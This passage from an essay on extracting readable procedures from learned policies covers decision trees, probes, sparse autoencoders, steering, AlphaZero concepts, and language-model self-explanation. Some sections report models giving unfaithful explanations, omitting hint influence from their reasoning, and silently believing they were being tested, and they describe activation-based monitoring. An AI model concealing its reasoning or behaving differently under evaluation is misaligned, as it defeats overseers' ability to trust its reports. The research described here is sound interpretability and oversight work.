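Even then, she needs to know how much each disagreement between the rules and the network lowers the score. In Garrido-Merchán's pole-balancing task, a list of nine rules agreed with the network on about 90 per cent of states but scored about 210, against the network's 490. In DoorKey, the rules agreed on about 91 per cent of states and scored almost as well as the network. A player can take a different route to the key and still reach it, but small errors in balancing a pole add up until it falls.

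He also calculated how much reward a program could lose in the worst case. For the fully trained networks in the two-room task, the rules disagreed with the networks on about 5 per cent of steps, and the worst-case loss was about 990 points. This limit is useless because the best possible score is only 0.81. When he added up the actual gains and losses from the disagreements, the rules scored 0.073 points higher than the networks.

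### Rules from drivers and pilots

Rules can also be sought directly in human demonstrations, without training a network. *Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Sharifi and Fallah, 2023) describes a method that does this for motorway driving. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples of something and none of the negative ones. The method produced ten rules, including one that says moving into the right-hand lane is dangerous if a faster car is behind on that side or a slower one is ahead.

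In 50 simulated drives in each direction, a car using the rules had no collisions. A car using a network trained on more than 160,000 recorded human decisions had six collisions in one direction and eight in the other.

But instead of taking the rules from those recordings, Sharifi and Fallah made up about a thousand traffic situations for each rule and labelled them using their own knowledge of driving. The program then found rules that matched every label. The result shows that sensible rules can drive better than a network trained on recordings, but not that anyone can extract such rules from what drivers do. Real recordings are inconsistent, for example when a driver sometimes holds the wheel still when he should correct, and Sharifi and Fallah acknowledge that their program handles mislabelled examples badly. The program also couldn't learn rules containing numbers other than 0 and 1.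 It could choose between speeding up, following and braking, but people had to write the formulas for how much to accelerate.

In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, Borys and Stepanova (2026) learned rules from demonstrations in a simulated block-building task. The rules also worked on harder tasks with unfamiliar objects. They describe the task's structure, which people can usually report anyway, but not how to grip a block.

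Another study from 2026, *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, compared how well rules and a neural network predicted which airport a pilot would choose in an emergency. The researchers surveyed professional pilots and expanded their answers into 7,140 scenarios. The network was right 82.2 per cent of the time, rules with a separate range for each variable 78.3 per cent, and rules with oval-shaped regions 86.3 per cent.

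So rules can be more accurate than a network, but the most accurate ones here were harder to read. A pilot can easily check a rule that gives a range for each variable. With an oval region, whether one value is acceptable depends on all the others. The comparison may have favoured ovals, because the researchers labelled the extra scenarios partly by their distance from the originals, and the points within a given distance form a rounded region. The pilots were answering a survey, so even the most accurate rules describe what they say they would do.

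### Is a tree with thousands of leaves an explanation?

All the extracted programs can run on a computer, so they pass one of the four tests of extraction easily. The other three are harder to pass together:

| Procedure | Can a person follow it? | Does it match the policy? | Does it match in new situations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong tree, 769 nodes | One decision at a time | It gets the same score | Unknown |
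| Racing program | Yes, with some engineering knowledge | No, it drives more slowly and smoothly | No, it finishes tracks where the network crashes |
| DoorKey rules | Yes | On about 91% of states | It gets a similar score on other grids |
| Spacecraft rules, about 300 | One decision at a time | On about 78% of states | Unknown |

The answers in the second column are judgements, because the researchers report no tests in which people read a program and predicted what it would do. Verma and colleagues wrote that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments".

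The half-cheetah tree has 9,757 nodes, of which 4,878 are questions and 4,879 are leaves. If it is reasonably balanced, a reader can trace any one decision through about 13 questions. The trace explains why the robot made that movement, in the sense that a different answer to one of the questions might have led to a different movement. But the next decision may end at a distant leaf, and nothing in the tree groups the leaves into steps such as pushing off or landing, so tracing decisions doesn't explain how the robot runs. A tree this large is hardly better than the network for understanding the skill as a whole.

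A large tree may also mean that useful terms are missing. The DoorKey tree needed 387 leaves because it had to list positions on the grid, and 14 were enough once "facing the key" was available as a term. For running, nobody has supplied terms that would similarly shrink the tree, and there may not be any.

These methods therefore work best when a task has a few variables that people have already named. Camera images are the clearest example of input they handle poorly. The Pong network played from images, but Bastani and colleagues gave their tree the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. A tree built on the shoelace robot's images would have to test the brightness of particular pixels, and those tests would mean something different as soon as the shoe moved. Classical inductive logic programming has the same problem. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) describes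 a compromise, in which a network turns images into statements about objects and readable rules determine the action. The rules are then only as clear as the network's criteria for applying a word like "loose", which nobody can read off its weights.

Contact and continuous force are difficult for a different reason. Each leaf of an ordinary decision tree gives a fixed output, so approximating a grip that tightens smoothly takes many leaves. Putting formulas at the leaves can reduce the number, but someone still has to measure the formulas' inputs, such as how far the lace has slipped. The shoelace robot has no force sensor, so its recordings don't contain tension and an extracted program couldn't refer to it.

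### Control code written by language models

Language models can now write a robot's program directly, without copying a trained policy. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) points out that people can read and edit such a program before it runs. The program can also call existing skills, including learned ones, so a line such as "grasp the lace" may look clear but start a neural network, much as Fodor's little man pushed a button for each instruction.

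How well the programs work depends heavily on which functions people provide. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models, and their success rates fell as it removed human-designed functions. *CodeActionBench* (2026) likewise treats the interface's information and functions as part of what a test measures.

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, tried giving this work to AI as well. One model wrote tools for movements such as picking up an object or pouring, and another used them on five simulated tasks. The second model succeeded 24 per cent of the time when it wrote its whole program in advance, and 56 per cent of the time when it used the same tools but looked at the result of each movement before choosing the next. A person using the tools succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts, so the tools were usually good enough.

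Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 60 per cent when it chose tools step by step, about the same as the best learned policy on the public leaderboard, which scored 58.1 per cent under slightly different conditions. But much of the skill was in choosing the next tool, and the language model did that without producing a reusable rule. Programs written in advance, which people can read, did worst on soft materials. They failed all ten attempts to fold clothes, a task on which the same learned policy succeeded 80 per cent of the time.

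In a larger test in November 2026, *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight AI agents hundreds of difficult simulated tasks. The agents could choose to control the robot directly, write a program or train a policy. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved 33.6 per cent of the tasks when it had only the robot's sensors and usually could not start again. It solved 77.5 per cent of a slightly smaller set when it could read the exact state of the simulation and retry without limit.

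The higher figure is weaker evidence about readable procedures than it seems. With unlimited retries, the agent usually had to submit only a fixed series of movements. This works because the scene always starts the same way, as it does for the two-motor shoelace machine. When the agents had only sensors and the simulation waited for them, they mostly controlled the robot directly and didn't produce a general program.

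One of the tasks was a game of robot soccer against a moving opponent. Agents that had the necessary hardware and software chose to train a neural network for it, and only the trained networks won.

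## What can be learned by looking inside the network?

A researcher who copies a policy into a decision tree needs only the policy's outputs. She can also record the network's activations, which are the intermediate results it computes before each output. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every new image. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of this internal activity to find out how a network computes its outputs.

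The shoelace network's activations might show whether it classifies each scene as "ready to tie" or "not ready", which videos of the robot cannot show. The three main tools for questions like this are probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders. In robotics, researchers have used them mostly on vision-language-action models, especially OpenVLA and π0.5.

### Probes

A probe is a small formula that tries to read one quantity from a network's activations. To look for "ready to tie", a researcher would follow these steps:

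1. Record the activations of one layer during many runs.
2. Label each moment 1 if the laces are ready and 0 if they are not.
3. Find weights w and a constant b that make w · h + b high at the moments labelled 1 and low at the others, where h is the list of activations.
4. Test the formula on new runs.

A linear probe only multiplies the network's activations by weights and adds them up. It does very little computing, so if it predicts something accurately, the activations probably already contained that information in a simple form.

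Probes often work. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier probes of OpenVLA that recovered information such as object positions with over 90 per cent accuracy in most layers. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) describes fitting a linear probe to π0.5 as a way to monitor the policy while it runs, using little computation. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that researchers can check a probe against the truth because they choose in advance the quantity it should predict.

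But a probe can succeed by reading a feature that is only correlated with the one it is meant to detect. If the grippers always move to the middle of the table once the laces are straight, a probe for "ready to tie" might be reading the position of the grippers. The driving policy that learned to brake when the brake light was on relied on a correlated feature in the same way. *Beyond Decodability* (Chrupała, 2026) lists correlated features among the limitations of ordinary probes.

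### Information that the policy does not use

Even when a probe reads the right quantity, the rest of the network may make little use of it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They put a robot in front of several objects and changed only the instruction, so that it named a different object that was also visible and within reach. They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two models that also learn to predict future images, FastWAM and LingBot-VA.

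| Policy | Setting | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Physical robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Physical robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Linear probes could still accurately recover the newly named object from the activations. Someone who saw only the probe results might have concluded that the policies understood the instruction and would follow it.

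The policies still made some use of language. On tasks where the scene alone does not determine what to do, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success rate from 98.0 to 11.7 per cent. Jiang and colleagues point out that many robot datasets repeatedly pair a scene with the same target, so the scene is usually enough to identify the task. Relying on the scene instead of the instruction is a form of causal confusion, and the policy's success rate on the original instructions would not reveal it.

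### Interventions

To find out whether a policy uses some information, a researcher can change the network's activations and watch what the robot does. She could push them in the probe's "ready to tie" direction while the laces are still tangled. If the robot then starts a bow, the policy probably uses that information. She would also need to try random pushes of the same size, because any large disturbance might change the robot's movements. If pushing in the probe's direction has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may also hold the same information elsewhere.

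Researchers can change a network's activations while it runs, which they call steering, or clamping when they hold a value fixed. Another method, injection, replaces the activations with ones recorded during a different run.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the features a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network used to find candidate features without labels. Researchers use one because a single activation usually has no clear meaning. The common explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than a layer has activations, so it spreads each feature over many activations, and each activation helps represent many features.

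The autoencoder tries to rebuild a list of activations x as a sum of a few directions:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ

Each uᵢ is a direction, which stands for one feature, and αᵢ is how active that feature is at the moment. Training makes this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, which pushes most of the αᵢ to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

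*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot reaching for a bowl. Six features have the values 0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0 and 0.5. The three active features represent the arm approaching the bowl, the gripper closing next and the arm moving down next. The feature for the gripper being near the bowl is zero, so the policy seems about to close the gripper too early.

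The autoencoder supplies only directions, and someone has to work out what they mean, often by looking at the moments when a feature is most active and writing down what those moments have in common. Ahmed and colleagues used a stricter rule. They listed possible names in advance, such as "bowl grasped", and accepted a name only if it was true at least 90 per cent of the time when the feature fired on new runs. For OpenVLA, these included runs of a task they had not used to build the method. An untrained copy of the network produced no features that passed, so the features come from training and not just from the method. Two autoencoders trained from different random starts shared 81 to 83 per cent of their named features, which suggests that nearly a fifth depend on chance.

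### Steering speed, height and direction

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found features without probes or autoencoders. Vision-language-action models usually start as networks trained on images and text, and many of their neurons still push the output towards particular words. The researchers picked out neurons associated with words such as "fast", "slow" and "up" and fixed their activity at a chosen value. In simulation, fixing the "up" neurons in the late layers raised the robot arm nearly as far as fixing those in all layers, while fixing those in the early layers had almost no effect.

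| Feature | Robot and policy | What steering did |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Simulated arm, OpenVLA | "Fast" neurons gave 27.73% more movement than "slow" ones on average |
| Speed | UR5 arm, π0-FAST | "Slow" reduced the movements the policy proposed; "fast" changed little |
| Height | UR5 arm, π0-FAST | "Low" lowered the arm's path; "high" changed little |
| Direction | Simulated arm, OpenVLA | For 12 of 14 features, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92% |
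| Direction | Simulated arm, π0.5 | The arm moved along the named axis, but the opposite way |

The first three rows come from Häon and colleagues and the last two from Ahmed and colleagues. The physical UR5 arm had only ten runs per condition. In the speed test, the arm always carried out the unsteered policy's movements while the researchers recorded what the steered versions would have done. So only the height test shows that steering changed how a physical robot moved. Steering still had more effect than adding a word such as "low" to the instruction.

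One feature in π0.5 was active when the policy was about to move in the positive x direction, and this description also held on new runs. But clamping it at a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent, while clamping random features gave 48 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal in the activation directions that ordinary probes use to predict the movement, so they attribute it to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions. The feature therefore reliably predicts this movement, but raising it to make the robot move that way has the opposite effect.

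Steering can also change several things at once. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of neurons associated with "slow" may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". An engineer who increased the group's activation to make a robot gentler might find that the robot stops partway through its task.

### Memorised demonstrations

Swann and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out whether a policy has general skills or has memorised its training examples. They counted the demonstrations in which each feature was active. A feature for grasping should fire in many different scenes, while a feature that reflects memorisation fires only in a few that look almost the same.

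Most of the features were memorised. A minority were general, including some for grasping and carrying. Steering these general features in simulation produced matching behaviour in different tasks and scenes. Training on a small robot dataset made memorisation worse, while a larger and more varied dataset gave more general features.

Ahmed and colleagues think Swann and colleagues' method exaggerated how much the policies had memorised. They say Swann and colleagues averaged the activations from every part of the image and instruction, then classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 for OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues analysed each part separately and found many features whose names still applied on new runs.

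*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a test that supports the worry about averaging. The robot policy π0.5 plans 50 steps of movement at a time, each with its own activations. The researchers averaged these 50 sets of activations, reconstructed the average with an autoencoder and put the result back into the running policy. The autoencoder accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variation in the averaged activations, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

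This shows that a reconstruction can score very well and still leave out what the skill depends on, much as a decision tree can agree with a policy on 95 per cent of steps and still fail at the task. It does not settle how many features are general.

### Replaying another task's path

Grant and colleagues also tested whether a policy goes to an object or to the place where the object usually is. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then injected them when it was given a different scene and instruction. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 runs, the robot followed the path from the first task. The effect was weaker in SmolVLA (52.1 per cent) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0 per cent).

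The experiment also worked on a physical UR10e arm. In one orientation, the arm switched to the injected task in all 26 runs, and in another it did so in 18 of 26. When the researchers moved the block 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs. It picked up the wrong block if there was one there, and otherwise its gripper closed on nothing.

They conclude that the policy contains motor programs tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The injection experiment is weaker evidence for this than the figures suggest. In the simulated tests, they overwrote activations in the last two layers of the part of π0.5 that produces movements. By that point the network has done nearly all its computing, so the injected activations probably already contained the movement itself. A policy that had located the object would probably also replay its old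 movement if someone overwrote its activations that late.

A simpler observation, made without altering any activations, is more convincing. A policy trained to put a can of soup in a basket did so reliably, but when the researchers moved the basket five centimetres to the left, it put the soup on the floor. A policy that used the basket's position properly should have coped with such a small change.

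### Ingredients and procedures

Together, these studies found features for speed, height, direction, grasping, carrying and the stage of a task. These are parts of a skill, but a procedure also has to specify which action to take in which conditions, how much force or movement to use, and what to do when a step goes wrong.

Ahmed and colleagues tested how well named features alone can explain a policy's failures. Their system, MIND, records which features are active at each moment and raises an alarm if the pattern differs too much from successful runs. A language model then writes a short note about the failure, using only this record. For example, if the feature for closing the gripper comes on before the one for being near the bowl, the language model can attribute the failure to closing the gripper too early.

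The alarm caught 99 per cent of failures on π0.5 in simulation, compared with 95 per cent for an alarm that used all the activations, and it gave half as many false alarms. The explanations were much less accurate. The note identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA and in about a third for π0.5. On a physical robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, it was right in 3 of 8. A fixed rule applied to the same record did about as well as the language model, so better writing would probably not make the notes more accurate. The researchers think MIND needs more features for the stages of a task.

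Finding more features might not be enough, though. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the policy follows the rule "close the gripper when it is near the bowl". Finding one feature for "near the bowl" and another for "closing next" does not show that the first causes the second. She could turn off "near the bowl" and see whether the gripper still closes, then turn it on too early and see whether the gripper closes in the air. Even if both results fitted the rule, she would still have to find out how near the gripper must be, and whether the rule holds for a cup or when the bowl starts to slip. Ahmed and colleagues took a step towards this by clamping individual decision features, but clamping shows how a feature affects the arm, not what activates it.

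Judged by the four tests of an extracted procedure, a list of named features is easy to read, but no machine could run it. Even a complete list might leave out part of the skill, because a policy can follow a pattern without having a feature that represents it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Part of a skill can still be useful to someone who already has most of the rest. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, not from demonstrations, so its concepts did not come from human games.

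The researchers compared AlphaZero's activations along the line of play that its search preferred with those along worse lines. They then looked for a direction v, using as few of the activations as possible, that satisfied this condition at every step t:

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations on the preferred line and zₜ⁻ the list on a worse one. If one direction separates the preferred line from the worse ones at every step, it may represent the reason AlphaZero preferred that line.

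This produced many directions, each a candidate concept. The researchers used each one to select example positions and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on them. They kept a concept only if that version then did better on new positions of the same kind, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent those concepts better than human games did.

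The grandmasters first chose moves in a set of puzzles, four for each concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred move and the lines it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 |
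| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 |

The last column is based on 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 after. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. All four players saw solutions for their concepts, so the experiment can't show whether other AlphaZero moves would have helped them as much. The researchers did make that comparison with student networks, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

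The grandmasters learned mainly from examples, with very little explanation in words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural move, which was to put a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White a few moves later. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called its move "clever" and explained what the pawn's advance had changed. He solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

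Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this puzzle as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. The description is accurate but would fit many good chess moves, so it is little help in choosing one, like the maxims that Ryle's chess player recited. The grandmaster learned something from the examples that the description left out.

The method relied on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from a few examples. They could already see a weak pawn and calculate several moves ahead, so they lacked only a new idea about when to do something. A beginner would probably have learned much less from the same puzzles. Someone learning a physical skill would have to practise the movement, however good the examples were.

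### Translating activity into text

The leading laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. This had proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Smith and his colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

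Some researchers are more hopeful about the original aim. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people misread the early evidence for superposition and that most individual neurons can be understood without a sparse autoencoder. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cats and cars, which seemed unrelated. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape found in both. In the same summary, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand under 0.01 per cent of what goes on inside the best models. Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers would still have to work out how thousands of them combine to produce a skill such as tying a bow.

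Lindsey considers it more practical to translate a network's activity into text, for example by reading out single words or ideas. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which does this for the middle layers of a language model. They found that some parts of the input gave very noisy readings, and that discarding these made the lens better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

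A more ambitious method produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work together:

1. The first copy receives a list of activations from the original model and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
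3. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the original ones.

These descriptions come from networks trained to describe a model's activations, not from asking the model to explain itself. During a safety check of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

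The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. They did become more informative during training in all three models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested. But a description with a low reconstruction error can still contain false statements. For example, it might include an invented detail that the second copy has learned to ignore when it reconstructs the activations.

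The method has so far been used on language models, where much of the activity is about things that people have words for. For a robot policy, the first copy might write "the loop is slipping, so tighten the grip". The second copy would have to estimate how fast the loop was slipping and how much to tighten. If its estimates were poor, the reconstruction error would roughly indicate how much the sentence had left out.

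Anthropic already monitors models in public use, using monitors built on tools that translate the models' internal activity into text. Lindsey does not think these tools are reliable enough yet to be the main line of defence.

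## Can a policy explain its own skill in words?

Tools that translate a network's activity into text examine the network from outside. A simpler approach with a language model is to ask it how it did a task.

Language models begin their training with imitation. In pretraining, a network learns to predict each next word in text that people wrote. If the text so far is the state and the next word is the action, pretraining maximises the same sum of log probabilities as behavioural cloning. Later training adds other methods, including reinforcement learning, but a language model first picks up skills such as adding and rhyming from examples, without anyone programming them.

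The shoelace network also learned from examples, but it can output only movements. A language model's examples include what people write about their skills, so it can also answer questions about its own, though those answers may or may not describe what the model did.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. They replaced parts of the network with an approximate copy built from 30 million features, many of which have a meaning people can name, and traced how the features affected one another. For 36 + 59, they found two computations running in parallel:

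- A rough computation adds something near 36 to something near 60 and arrives at a sum near 92.
- A precise computation uses only the last digits. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to an answer ending in 5.

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

The last-digit feature also becomes active in text with no plus sign, such as a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where finding the publication year means adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to add.

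The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. Internal analysis of that prompt showed the same parallel computations as before, so the model had described a method it did not use.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model gave this answer because it learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, and people who explain 36 + 59 usually describe carrying. It learns to do arithmetic separately, from text that gives the sum without the working, so it can use any method that predicts the right digits. Nothing in pretraining compares the explanation with the computation. The shoppers who said they chose based on the fabric also gave the sort of reason people usually give.

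The schoolbook method does well on two of the four tests for an extracted procedure, because a person can follow it and a machine can run it. It also gives the same answers as the model, but it has low fidelity to how the model gets them.

Someone who saw only the model's answers might not be able to tell a schoolbook mistake from a poor rough sum. An answer of 85 instead of 95 could come from forgetting to carry, or from a rough sum of 88 instead of 92. Sums without a carry would be more revealing. If the model answered 63 instead of 73 for 32 + 41, a poor rough sum would be a more likely explanation than a schoolbook mistake, because there is nothing to carry.

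The tracing method relies on an imperfect copy of the model, and Lindsey and colleagues found that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case shows that a model can do one thing and describe another, but not how often this happens.

### Written reasoning and hints

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more likely to be accurate than an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use it to work out the answer.

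Anthropic found examples of both accurate and invented reasoning. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's features included the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. If the prompt hinted at the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

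Tracing features by hand is slow, so most experiments use hints in a different way:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a user's opinion that the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Count how often the written reasoning acknowledges this.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues used this design in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. People still quote these figures, but both models are now old.

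*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and as low as 35.5 per cent for another kind.

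These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young interprets this gap as the models suppressing the acknowledgement. The gap may also arise because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

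The result can also depend on whether a hint helps. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. *CRoS* (2026), which describes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, uses a stricter test. It gives only wrong hints, on questions that the model otherwise answers correctly. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

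Even a perfect score would leave most of the procedure unexplained. A model that writes "the user suggested C, so I chose C" has named one cause of its answer, which experimenters can check because they added the hint themselves. They can't check the other causes this way, such as whatever led the model to choose a different answer before the hint was added.

### Training a model to describe itself

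If a model's explanations are inaccurate because training never compared them with its computations, one remedy is to add that comparison. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They intervened in a model many times and recorded the results, trained a copy of the model to predict those results in words, and tested the copy on new interventions.

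Some interventions changed the model's activations. For example, the researchers might give the model the prompt "Paris is the capital of" and inject activations from "Rome is the capital of". The copy had to predict whether the answer would change from "France" and, if so, to what. Other interventions removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. A prediction counted as correct only if every part was right.

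| Who explained the model Qwen3-8B | Injected activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| A trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| A different model with the same training, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without the training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The training clearly helped. The copy also did better than the other model, which suggests that it used some access to its own workings instead of only learning general patterns in how language models behave. Getting better at a task does not seem to improve self-explanation in the same way. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), training on examples of self-explanation made explanations more faithful in most settings, while training on the correct answers to the task often raised faithfulness by less than 0.01 or lowered it.

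Li and colleagues' copy explained the original model, which did not change, rather than itself. Training a model to explain itself may alter its behaviour, and its explanations could then be out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained models on explanations of the models' original behaviour and penalised changes to that behaviour. The behaviour still changed a little, and the explanations changed with it. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanation matched the new behaviour 79, 82 and 63 per cent of the time on three tasks, although no training example had described the new behaviour.

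Guo and colleagues also looked for a shared cause inside the network. They injected activations at many places and measured how much each injection changed the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 for a model trained without the penalty. The explanation therefore seems to depend on much of the same activity as the behaviour. In the addition case, by contrast, the model appears to have learned its explanation and its method separately.

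Another precaution is to ask about something a model could not guess from human writing. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a design in which a language model learns to make choices for a fictitious character. When choosing between flats, for example, the character might care a great deal about light but very little about rent. The experimenters pick these preferences at random and never state them, so the model has to learn them from the character's choices. They then ask the model how much weight the character gives to each attribute. Because the preferences are random, an accurate report must come from what the model learned. In a similar experiment, *Self-Interpretability* (2025), GPT-4o reported its weights with moderate accuracy before it had been trained to report them.

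*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, concludes that some failures of self-explanation may come from current training methods rather than a fundamental limit. The results support this, but only for questions with short answers that experimenters can check, such as whether the answer would change without the hint or how much rent matters. To train a robot to explain how it ties a bow, researchers would first need a large set of correct explanations, which nobody has. Li and colleagues also warn that in high-stakes uses, people must always check a model's descriptions of itself with more rigorous methods.

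### Robots that write before they move

Some robots now write text before they act. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained the vision-language-action model OpenVLA to write the following before each movement:

1. the task, in its own words
2. a plan
3. the current subtask, with a brief reason for it
4. a simple movement, such as "move left"
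5. the position of the gripper in the image
6. the name and position of each object in the image

Zawalski and colleagues used other AI models to add this text to an existing set of recordings, and the people who demonstrated the tasks wrote none of it. One model described the scene and another located the objects. A program worked out each movement phrase from what the arm did over the next four time steps. Google's Gemini then wrote a plan and reasons to fit the instruction, the description and the movements. The researchers labelled more than 2.5 million steps in seven days.

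The reasons are therefore Gemini's guesses about why a person might have moved that way. A policy that copies them learns to give plausible reasons, much as Claude learned to describe carrying. The guesses may still be correct, since it is easy to guess why someone moves towards a carrot after being told to pick it up.

Google DeepMind's robots use a similar method. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that can break a task, such as sorting clothes, into short written steps like "move gripper to the left so that it is closer to the clothes", and then turn each step into movement. The developers point out that people can read these steps to see what the robot plans to do next.

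### Better performance and better explanations

The claim that this text makes robots perform better is separate from the claim that it explains their movements.

There is strong evidence that written reasoning improves a policy's performance. In Zawalski and colleagues' work, it raised OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points on tasks with new objects, scenes and instructions, without any new demonstrations. Gemini Robotics 1.5 also made considerably more progress on multi-step tasks when its written thinking was switched on.

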